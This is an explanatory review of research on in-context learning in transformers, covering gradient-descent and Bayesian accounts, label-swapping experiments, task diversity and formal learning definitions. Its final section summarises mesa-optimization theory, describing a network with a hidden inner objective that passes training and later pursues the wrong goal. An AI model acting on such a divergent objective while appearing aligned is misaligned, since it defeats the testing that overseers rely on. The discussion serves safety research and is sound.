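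The transformer did well only on inputs in the directions covered by its training, whereas least squares works in any direction. Its error rose steadily as the researchers mixed in more unfamiliar directions. Restricting the rules instead of the inputs gave similar results. Even on familiar problems, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were more than enough examples to determine the rule. Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these transformers generalise.

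This result rules out a general-purpose method, but it is weaker evidence against a method that training has fitted to a certain kind of problem. Every training input was zero in the ten missing directions, so the weights that handle those directions had no effect on the training score. A network that took sensible gradient steps in the other ten directions and meaningless ones in the missing directions would have scored as well in training. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because on blended inputs the transformer also differed from a version of least squares that ignored the missing directions.

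A second weakness is imprecision. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' squared error stopped improving at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. The networks struggled to learn even exact multiplication. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) separately examines whether the design of transformers prevents a more precise method and whether training fails to find one.

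The limits on how widely a transformer can generalize usually matter more to a risk assessor than tiny numerical errors. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests where those limits lie. A transformer trained on multiples of a single cosine wave did badly on combinations of three different waves. When the training problems spanned all the component waves, it made almost no error, even on combinations that had no chance of appearing in training. If this carries over to language models, a list of the tasks in the training data would understate what a model can learn from a prompt, because the model may also be able to learn combinations of them.

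### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A rival account dates from 2021, when Sang Michael Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. As Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) summarise it in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, the model picks up many tasks during pretraining, and the examples in a prompt then point it to the appropriate one. In Bayesian terms, the model weighs each known task $t$ by its probability given the examples $D$ and averages the tasks' predictions:

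$$p(y \mid x_q, D) = \sum_t p(y \mid x_q, t)\; p(t \mid D)$$

Suppose that training contained only two rules, equally often. Rule A doubles the first number and adds the second. Rule B doubles the first and adds three times the second. The example $(1,0) \to 2$ fits both rules. For $(1,1)$, rule A predicts 3 and rule B predicts 5, so the Bayesian answer is their average, 4. A second example, $(0,1) \to 1$, eliminates rule B, and the prediction becomes 3. Gradient descent with a step size of 2 also reached 3.

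The two accounts give different predictions if the first example is $(1,0) \to 4$. The simplest linear rule that fits is to multiply the first number by four and add the second, which gives 5 for $(1,1)$, and gradient descent with a step size of 2 also predicts 5. None of the Bayesian learner's rules fits the examples. If it allows for errors in the answers, it will choose rule A as the closest and predict about 3. On an unfamiliar task, therefore, gradient descent follows the examples, while a Bayesian learner is limited to the rules it already has. The Bayesian learner does better on a familiar task with few examples, because those rules fill in what the examples leave out.

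Often the accounts do not conflict, because Bayesian inference specifies the best answer and gradient descent is one way to compute an answer. If the coefficients come from a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$, and the answers contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the best Bayesian prediction comes from ridge regression, which picks the coefficients $w$ that make this total as small as possible:

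$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error on the examples, and the second is a penalty on large coefficients. Noisier answers make the penalty heavier, which keeps the coefficients closer to zero. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, and each time the version of ridge regression closest to their large transformer was the one Bayesian theory recommends. When the answers contain no errors, the formula reduces to least squares, so the close match in their main experiment supports both accounts.

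Tests on unfamiliar tasks can help show whether a transformer works like an ideal Bayesian learner for its training data or like least squares. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports an experiment in which transformers were trained on only a limited range of linear rules. On rules outside that range, they did better than the ideal Bayesian learner, so they had not fully become that learner. On rules within a narrow training range, they beat least squares when the prompt was short, as a learner with useful prior knowledge should. The trained networks seem to fall somewhere between the two accounts, and the variety of the training tasks affects where.

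### Context as a temporary change to a layer

Regression experiments provide little evidence about ordinary prompts. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) offers a mathematical result that covers any prompt. The result concerns a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network.

Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a token when the model reads it alone, and $a_C$ the output when the context $C$ comes before it. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this output by a matrix of weights, $W$. With the context, the product is $W a_C$. Dherin and colleagues ask what change to the weights would give the same product without the context. The change $\Delta W$ must satisfy

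$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$$

Provided that $a$ is not zero, the smallest change that works is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by $a$ confirms this, since $a^\top a$ equals $\lVert a \rVert^2$ and cancels, leaving $W(a_C - a)$. The change has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of a single row. For example, if $W$ is the identity matrix, $a = (1,0)$ and $a_C = (1,1)$, the formula changes a single entry of $W$ from 0 to 1. The altered matrix then turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, just as the context did.

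Reading a prompt therefore has the same effect on the output as temporarily editing the block's weights. In the revised version, Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacks of blocks and check it on a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agree to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends an earlier version of the result and again finds a change of rank one.

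The identity is very weak evidence of learning because it holds for any context. A shopping list or a string of random characters produces a weight change, just as twenty solved problems do. The identity also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which can do nothing useful. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also show that the successive changes, as the model reads each token, can be written as steps of gradient descent, but they note that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way. The model also never carries out the weight change, which is a different calculation that would have produced the same output.

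In experiments on regression problems, they compared the implied weight changes with real fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error at a similar rate, and the changes pointed in similar directions. They also replaced attention with a recurrent layer, an older design that reads tokens one at a time into a running memory. The identity still held, but the implied changes did not converge as the prompt grew longer. So whether a context produces useful learning depends on the network's design and training, which the identity does not account for.

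The implied change also differs for every token, so no single edit to the weights reproduces the context's effect exactly. To approximate it with one edit, Dherin and colleagues took a one-layer transformer trained on regression, computed the implied changes for up to 100 inputs, and fitted a single fixed change to them. With enough inputs, the edited network performed almost as well without examples in its prompt as the original did with them, including on new inputs. This suggests that someone could turn a prompt's effect into a lasting change to the weights, but so far the demonstration covers only a very small network.

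### Whether large language models work this way

The regression experiments trained transformers specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models train on general text and learn to use examples in a prompt as a by-product. Damai Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that pretrained GPT-style models also perform gradient descent when they read examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a bolder claim than the one about regression. In the regression work, gradient descent adjusts the few coefficients of a small model implicit in the network's activity. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning the language model itself.

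One test had a model answer the same question without examples, with examples in the prompt, and without examples after fine-tuning on those examples. If in-context learning resembles fine-tuning, the prompt examples and the fine-tuning should shift the model's internal activity in the same direction. The similarity between the two shifts is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

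Deutch and colleagues found two problems with this test. One was a rescaling step that inflated the scores, to the point where two random and unrelated shifts could score 0.25. The other was the lack of a suitable baseline. They repeated the test with a corrected measure and included a network with no training at all, which cannot learn from examples in its prompt. These were the similarities on five sets of language tasks:

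| Dataset | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: sentiment | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5: sentiment, five grades | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR: film reviews | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj: subjective or factual | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB: does one text follow from another? | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

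For attention output, the similarity was at least as high in the untrained network as in the trained one on four of the five datasets, so a similarity of this size cannot be evidence of learning. For attention scores, the trained network's similarity was clearly higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on two other datasets, but most of the similarities are low.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that each layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, while ordinary fine-tuning adjusts each layer using information from later layers as well. When they fine-tuned each layer using only information from earlier layers, the average similarity to in-context learning over six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. A restricted form of gradient descent may therefore describe in-context learning better than ordinary fine-tuning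 does, though still poorly.

Shen and colleagues focused on how the order of examples affects LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages their errors, so the order makes no difference. But when the researchers put the same eight examples into the prompt in ten different orders, the model's predictions changed considerably. Reordering the examples had a larger effect in the prompt than in fine-tuning with methods that process examples one at a time, for which order does matter. The result is also evidence against the model doing exact Bayesian inference, since a Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent would ignore their order.

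Two of their other objections concern the weights in the von Oswald construction. First, the weights include the factor $\eta/N$, so they would have to change with the number of examples, and the construction does not explain how fixed weights could work for different numbers of examples. Second, at the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. The second objection is weaker because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, many different weights perform the same calculation, and because a learning procedure might occupy only a small part of a large model.

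Shen and colleagues tested whether in-context learning matches fine-tuning only part of a model. They fine-tuned a single layer's value weights, where earlier work suggested the implicit model might be, but the results still differed from those of in-context learning. They could not test every possible part, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis. The evidence is fairly strong that reading examples is not the same as fine-tuning the whole model, but it leaves open whether large models run smaller learning procedures on some tasks.

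Another result from LLaMA-7B suggests a different explanation for much of its in-context learning. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified news stories by topic with 42% accuracy. It took 512 examples to reach 69%, but the model achieved comparable accuracy with far fewer examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompt may help the model recognise the task and draw on what it already knows about it, which would explain why a few examples are enough.

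## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Examples in a prompt can help a model through task recognition, task learning or both. In task recognition, the examples indicate which task the user wants, and the model can already do it. In task learning, they supply a rule the model did not have. An ordinary prompt allows both, so a good score does not show which one produced it.

### Changing the labels

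Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two by changing the labels in the examples. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They compared three versions of the prompt:

- With *correct labels*, the model can use both recognition and learning.
- With *random labels*, each review is marked "positive" or "negative" by chance. The model can still see that the task is about sentiment, but it can learn nothing from which label goes with which review.
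- With *abstract labels*, arbitrary characters such as 0 and 1 replace the words, and the prompt does not mention sentiment. The model has to work out from the pairs which character goes with which kind of review.

Pan and colleagues assigned the characters afresh for every prompt, because they had found that models already associate "0" with negative. They define recognition as a prediction that depends on the example inputs $x_i$ and the example labels $y_i$, but not on how they pair up:

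$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

A model that only recognises the task would therefore give the same answer if someone shuffled the labels among the examples.

The experiment covered 16 sets of classification tasks and three families of base models: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and Meta's LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about ten points after eight examples.

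With abstract labels, small models performed badly, and more examples barely helped. Large models improved steeply as they received more examples, and with 32 examples the largest did much better than they had with random labels. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with correct labels. The largest LLaMA model improved in the same way but did not quite match its accuracy with correct labels.

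This helps explain why Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that wrong labels in the examples reduced performance only slightly, which suggested that models only recognise tasks. Pan and colleagues point out that most of those tests used models with 13 billion weights or fewer. In larger models, the performance gap between correct and random labels widened.

The random-label test measures recognition imperfectly, because random labels mislead a model that tries to learn from the pairs. Recognition could have improved with model size while this effect cancelled out the gain.

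The abstract-label results show only a limited kind of new learning. A large model that works out that 1 means positive has learned a label it could not have known beforehand, but it could probably already tell good reviews from bad ones. The invented word "vek" in the parcel example has the same problem. Accuracy with abstract labels also rose more slowly on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be "an advanced form" of task recognition, in which the model matches the examples to concepts from pretraining.

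### Separate attention heads

An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own relevance scores and adds its output to the model's internal state. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) searched six open models for heads that specialise in recognition or learning. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families and had 3 to 34 billion weights.

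Their method relies on how a model chooses its next token. Every token has a vector, and the model favours tokens whose vectors line up with its final internal state. With two possible labels, the two label vectors define a plane. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in this plane. Its learning score measures how far the output $a$ favours the correct label's vector $u_c$ over the wrong label's vector $u_w$, relative to the recognition score:

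$$\text{learning score} = \frac{a \cdot (u_c - u_w)}{\text{recognition score}}$$

With more than two labels, the top line is an average over the wrong ones.

For example, let the vector for "positive" be $(1,0,0)$ and the vector for "negative" be $(0,1,0)$, and suppose "positive" is correct. A head with the output $(2,2,1)$ has a recognition score of 2.8 and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with the output $(1,-1,3)$ has a lower recognition score of 1.4, but its learning score is also 1.4 because it promotes the correct label and suppresses the other.

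Yang and colleagues found that largely different heads scored highly on the two measures, and that they could impair recognition and learning separately by disabling heads. They also examined induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. Many researchers had regarded these as the main mechanism behind in-context learning. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognition but only about the top 50% for learning. They seem mainly to narrow the answer down to the labels in use.

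According to Yang and colleagues, models often do badly without examples because their internal state is poorly aligned with the set of possible labels. Adding the output of recognition heads corrects the alignment, so in such cases the model already had the ability to do the task.

The separation of heads does not show that models learn new rules, because these definitions are narrower than the ones Pan and colleagues use. Recognition here means only identifying the set of labels. A "learning" head is any head that helps pick the right label, even if the model had mastered the task in pretraining.

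### How varied the training tasks must be

To know whether a rule is new to a model, researchers need to control what the model saw in training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with small transformers and the kind of linear regression problem used earlier in the debate over gradient descent. Each rule had eight coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples with small random errors in the answers. They trained the transformers on a fixed set of $M$ rules, rather than a new rule for every problem, and varied $M$. They then tested the transformers on rules from outside the set.

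They compared each transformer with two ideal learners. One is a Bayesian learner that knows only the $M$ training rules and weights rule $w^{(i)}$ by how well it fits the examples so far:

$$p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the error variance, which was 0.25. The other ideal learner uses ridge regression, which allows for any coefficients drawn from a normal distribution.

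The difference appears when the rule is new. Suppose the training set contained only the coefficients $(2,1)$ and $(2,3)$, and the true rule is $(2,2.5)$. After the example $(0,1) \to 2.5$, the learner limited to those two rules gives 98% of the weight to $(2,3)$. It predicts 4.96 for $(1,1)$, but the right answer is 4.5. Repeating the example moves its prediction even closer to 5. More evidence increases its weight on the wrong rule, whereas ridge regression would approach the right one.

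With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the learner limited to those rules and did badly on new ones. With more training rules, they began to outperform that learner on new rules. The effect of training on more problems per rule reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, the transformers moved towards choosing among their training rules as the number of problems per rule grew, while above it they moved towards ridge regression and their predictions on new rules became nearly optimal.

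This is good evidence of novelty, because the transformers solved problems whose rules were certainly absent from their training. They had learned something more general than their training strictly rewarded. This lowered their training score somewhat, since a learner that knew only the training rules would get the best possible score.

The threshold differs between models. A smaller network crossed it at roughly 2,900 rules. More layers, wider layers or more coefficients per rule all raised it, while a stronger penalty on large weights during training lowered it. There is also no obvious way to count the "tasks" in a collection of web text, so nobody can tell which side of the threshold a language model is on.

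### Accuracy against simplicity

The transformers' behaviour above the threshold is puzzling, since memorising the training rules would have given them a better training score. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression, on estimating the mix of balls in an urn from repeated draws, and on a classification problem. In all three settings, behaviour moved between a memorising strategy, which assumes that the task is one seen in training, and a generalising strategy, which allows for any task of the same kind.

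Their model treats the choice as a weighing of evidence. The log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the amount of training and $D$ is the number of training tasks. $\Delta L$ is how much more accurate memorising is on the training data. The last term penalises the memorising strategy for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the model to the transformers' behaviour.

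Early in training, the penalty dominates and the simpler, generalising strategy prevails. Evidence for memorising accumulates as training continues and can eventually outweigh the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\Delta L = 0.1$. If the penalty is 10, the two strategies are level after 10,000 training steps. If more training tasks double the penalty to 20, the strategies are level only after 40,000 steps. In practice, more tasks also reduce $\Delta L$, because a long list of memorised rules starts to give the same answers as the general method. This further delays the switch to memorising.

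With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs closely, explaining on average 97% of the variation in linear regression. It also accounts for the otherwise puzzling finding that some models learn to handle new tasks and then lose the ability as training continues. The tests used problems from the training tasks, so they are better evidence of which strategy a transformer uses than of how accurate it is on new tasks.

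Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are many training tasks. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, longer training always moved the transformer towards memorising, though very slowly when tasks were numerous. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since the switch to memorising could take longer than any realistic training run, and might never happen if the two strategies give almost identical answers.

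Wider networks also memorised more, so a larger model is not automatically better at learning new tasks. This seems to conflict with what Pan and colleagues found, but Wurgaft and colleagues varied size while holding the training tasks fixed, whereas larger language models normally also train on more text. Their findings do suggest caution about reusing test results after further training, because the model could have become better or worse at generalising.

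### Rules outside the training range

In those experiments, the new rules came from the same bell curve as the training rules. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* includes a harder test, in which the range of training rules was limited. Each rule was a list of ten coefficients, which one can picture as an arrow of fixed length in ten dimensions. The researchers trained transformers on arrows within a certain angle of a central direction and tested them on arrows outside that angle.

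When the angle was less than about 120°, the transformers did well only on rules inside the training range. Above that angle, they did about equally well in every direction, including the opposite one. When the answers contained random errors, this change happened at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, most directions are roughly at right angles to any given one, so a range of 120° already covers about 94% of all directions, and 135° covers more than 99%. The transformers therefore needed training on nearly all directions before they could handle the rest well. They had partial success much sooner, already outperforming the ideal Bayesian learner on distant rules at a range of 45°, which covers less than 1% of all directions.

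The number of training rules mattered as well as their range. A transformer trained on too few rules failed on new ones, even inside the training range. With enough rules from a narrow range, it succeeded only inside that range. It succeeded everywhere only when trained on many rules from a wide range. The researchers saw similar switches between these outcomes in some nonlinear problems.

All these rules were linear, so the transformers were always learning new rules of a familiar kind. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) reports that when the relation between inputs and answers is of an unfamiliar kind, models fall back on functions from pretraining. The researchers accept that a model can learn new instances of a familiar kind of task. They also point out that when a large language model appears to learn a new function from its prompt, it may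 have seen similar functions in statistical data during pretraining, and this is hard to rule out.

### Whether in-context learning meets a formal definition

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, approached the question through a formal definition and then a very large experiment. The definition comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In de Wynter's version, a learner $f$ sees labelled examples drawn from one distribution $P$. It has learned the task if its error on a new set of cases $E$, drawn from any other distribution $Q$, is very likely to stay below some limit $\epsilon$:

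$$\Pr[\text{error}(f,E) \le \epsilon] \ge 1-\delta$$

Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ must be less than one half.

The definition does not require a learner to store what it learns or to change its weights. A language model with a set of examples in its prompt takes in a new case and returns a label, so it can count as a learner. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning. The definition therefore applies, but whether a model satisfies it on a given task depends on the model's error rate, which only an experiment can measure. The requirement is also stricter than in the usual form of PAC learning, where the training and test cases come from the same distribution.

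The experiment used nine artificial tasks with as little ordinary language as possible, so that the models would have to rely on the prompt. In eight of them the answer was yes or no. Four models took part: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. De Wynter gave them between 0 and 100 examples and several styles of prompt, including examples alone, examples with a description of the task, and chain-of-thought prompts. The main results comprise 1.89 million predictions per model. (Another passage in the paper gives 1.89 million as the size of the full suite, but the number of prompt styles and test sets fits the per-model figure better.)

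De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of cases, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%. These are the best results for each task, in per cent:

| Task | Average across models | Best single model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain the sequence "abcabb"? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89 | 93 | – |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81 | 94 | 84 |
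| Does a string contain an even number of zeros? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Do some moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77 | 83 | – |
| Is the result of adding and removing items from a stack right? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Do some moves lead through a maze to the exit? | 63 | 70 | – |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16 | 20 | – |

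The conventional methods, which were simple ones such as decision trees, beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tested them. The comparison is not quite even, because the conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples and the language models were given at most 100.

Accuracy generally peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than people often put in a prompt. In one maze task, prompts containing only examples gave an average accuracy of 9% with two examples and 77% with a hundred. The question has only two possible answers, so 9% is much worse than guessing. Many of the failures with few examples were answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from the models learning what kind of answer to give.

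Another result is harder to explain by recognition alone. De Wynter replaced the task description with random words, and with enough examples, accuracy on most tasks came close to accuracy with the real description. The models must have inferred the rule, or something close to it, from the examples. A network with random weights scored zero on all five tasks de Wynter gave it, so this ability came from training.

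De Wynter nevertheless concludes that in-context learning has a limited ability to generalise, for two reasons. The first is that performance varied greatly between similar tasks. A simple machine with a fixed number of states can both find "abcabb" and check a route through a maze, yet average accuracy on the two tasks differed by 31 points. The second reason is that accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. Across five test sets, each further from the examples than the last, average accuracy fell by about 1.4 points per set with chain-of-thought prompts, compared with 0.4 points with examples alone.

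These declines are smaller than de Wynter's word "brittle" might suggest. They may understate the problem, because many of the averages were already close to 50%, where accuracy has little room to fall. The shift also changed more than one thing at once. In the string-reversal task, the most distant test set contained strings more than six times as long as the originals, so some of the decline probably reflects harder cases rather than a failure to learn the rule.

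Except with chain-of-thought prompts, de Wynter limited the models' answers to three tokens. This is an important restriction because it made them check a maze or count zeros without writing anything down. The study also left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still to be inconsistent across tasks and to struggle with complex ones. In an earlier abstract, de Wynter called in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm", but the February 2026 version omits the phrase.

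### Copying random tokens

Another way to ensure a task is new is to build it from random tokens. Niu, Dutta and colleagues did this in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), using Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion weights and Llama models of up to 8 billion. Two of the researchers, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, also worked on the 2024 paper behind the Bath announcement.

In the simplest task, the prompt contained a random sequence of tokens, then other random tokens, then the start of the first sequence again, and the model had to supply the next token. Pythia models with 410 million weights or more did this with 93% to 100% accuracy, while those with 70 million or fewer almost always failed. Because the sequences were random, the models could not have memorised them in training. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "a truly novel capability" and not just a by-product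 of leaked test data.

Their other experiments showed how easily this ability weakens. Inserting ten unrelated tokens into the middle of the repeated pattern cut the largest Pythia model's accuracy from 99.9% to 70.7%. In a different task, each example showed a list of four words followed by the word from a certain position, and the model had to pick the word from the same position in a new list. The largest Pythia model scored 78% for the first position and 90% for the last, but only 22% and 30% for the two in the middle. Choosing at random would score 25%, so the model had barely learned the middle positions.

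Even simple copying was less accurate when the tokens were rare. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between accuracy and a rough measure of rarity was −0.76. This conflicts with a strict reading of Catherine Olsson and colleagues' 2022 claim that models can continue a repeated pattern whatever tokens it contains. Niu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that models carry out an independent symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that works the same way on any symbols. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and then persisted, so longer training alone seems unlikely to remove it.

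The evidence is strong against an exact algorithm but weaker against an approximate one. A model may represent rare tokens poorly because it has had less training on them. It could then follow a general copying procedure and still make mistakes because it confuses the symbols, much as a person might miscopy an unfamiliar alphabet.

Niu and colleagues also found a jump that did not depend on the scoring method. The largest Pythia model could barely copy after 512 training steps but showed a clear ability to copy after 1,000. The probability it gave to the correct token, which is a continuous measure, jumped in the same interval. They caution that no versions of the model were saved in between, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks. On harder tasks, improvement was gradual and predictable.

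### How new and how general

The experiments suggest that models can learn new things from a prompt, though mostly modest ones. Models picked up label assignments, coefficients and sequences that their weights could not have contained. But the operations they needed, such as judging sentiment, fitting a linear rule or repeating a pattern, were either all they had been trained on or very common in ordinary text. None of these studies clearly shows a model using its prompt to learn a type of operation it had never practised.

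That gives a risk assessor only limited reassurance. A dangerous procedure may consist entirely of familiar operations in an order the model has never seen, and a prompt could supply that order.

The evidence for generality is weaker. Success on new cases depended on how well training had covered similar tasks, and outsiders rarely know which tasks a commercial language model's training covered. De Wynter's results also show that success on one task poorly predicts success on another that looks formally similar. An assessor cannot safely infer from a model's success or failure on one task how it would perform on related ones.

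The age and size of the models tested limit how far these findings apply to current ones. The studies of training diversity used small networks trained from scratch, and Pan and colleagues used base models from 2023 or earlier. Yang and colleagues and de Wynter tested newer models, of which GPT-4o was probably the strongest, but none of these studies included a reasoning model. Learning from abstract labels improved with model size, so the older results are more likely to understate than overstate what current models can learn from a prompt. Reasoning models can also write out intermediate steps, which would help with tasks such as following a maze or tracking a stack. De Wynter's models usually had to answer such tasks at once.

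## Whether an internal learning algorithm brings goals of its own

If a network can work out a new rule from its prompt, it contains some procedure for finding rules that fit. Some safety researchers worry that such a procedure could pursue an aim its developers did not choose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the standard account of this worry, predates GPT-3. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system itself explicitly represents.

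Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a training algorithm can search for weights that classify images well and produce a network that does no searching of its own.

### How the objectives can come apart

Training has a base objective, which is the score the training algorithm uses to choose between possible weights. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, it also has an inner objective, the score it uses to choose between possible outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi$ for a way of behaving, they summarise the relation as

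$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

The left-hand equation does not include the inner objective. Training rewards good behaviour on the training data, whichever inner objective produces it.

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it scores a point for reaching a door. In these mazes, the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a later maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may still navigate skilfully but pursue the wrong objective by going to the furniture.

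Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways for a network to do well in training with the wrong objective, mostly using a cleaning robot:

| Mismatch | Inner objective | Why it works in training | What could go wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping cleans the floor | The robot scatters the dust and sweeps it up again |
| Instrumental | Get dust into the vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | The robot vacuums the soil out of a potted plant |
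| Approximate | An imperfect copy of the base objective | The two nearly agree | The differences matter in unfamiliar cases |
| Suboptimal | Reduce the amount of stuff in existence | The robot wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | The robot discovers its mistake and stops cleaning |

The last row applies directly to in-context learning. The robot's objective never changes, but its behaviour does once it learns something about the world. A model with a bad objective could therefore pass its tests and then misbehave after reading a document, without any change to its weights. This requires the model to have the bad objective already. The document only corrects the mistake that had kept the objective harmless.

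### A learner inside a sequence predictor

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), a group at Google and ETH Zürich, reported inner optimizers in small transformers in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained the transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are trained to do. In the group's earlier work, which included constructing an attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent, they had trained networks explicitly to learn from examples with answers.

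Each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest sequences, a hidden matrix $W^*$ turned each item into the next, with some random noise:

$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \epsilon_t$$

The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so the network could not get the best score by memorising matrices. One harder version gave the network only part of the system's state, and another used a nonlinear rule.

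Suppose, for example, that the matrix rotates points by a quarter turn. The sequence begins $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, and the next item should be $(0,-1)$. The context contains two examples of the rule, $(1,0) \to (0,1)$ and $(0,1) \to (-1,0)$, but nothing marks them as examples. According to von Oswald and colleagues, the first attention layer pairs them up by copying each item alongside the one that follows. Later layers then fit a matrix $\Phi$ to the pairs by reducing the squared error

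$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

and apply $\Phi$ to the latest item. Some of the later layers' work consists of rescaling the inputs so that a single gradient step lands close to the best answer. For nonlinear rules, feed-forward networks first transform the items, as in the group's earlier work on curves.

Probes supported this division of labour. After training, a probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When the network saw only part of the state, a probe could recover several earlier items, as the theory predicts, because one item is then not enough to determine the next. Probes recovered the next item and the rescaled inputs more accurately in deeper layers and with longer contexts.

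The researchers also found that, as the context grew, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as that of seven steps of their theoretical algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the network, which makes the match stronger evidence than if they had fitted one to the other. The evidence is most direct for simplified networks with linear attention, where they could replace 3,200 numbers per attention head with 16 and lose almost nothing. For complete transformers the evidence is indirect, because it comes only from probes and the similarity in errors.

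The trained networks could also do linear regression from examples in the prompt, without further training, but not as well as possible. They still paired every item with the next, so they used the answer to one problem to predict the next question. With $n$ examples, this creates $n-1$ false pairs. This is a mild form of the mismatch Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because the networks kept using a procedure that suited training but not the new task. However, they did not act to preserve the procedure, and fine-tuning a single separator token between the examples improved their performance considerably.

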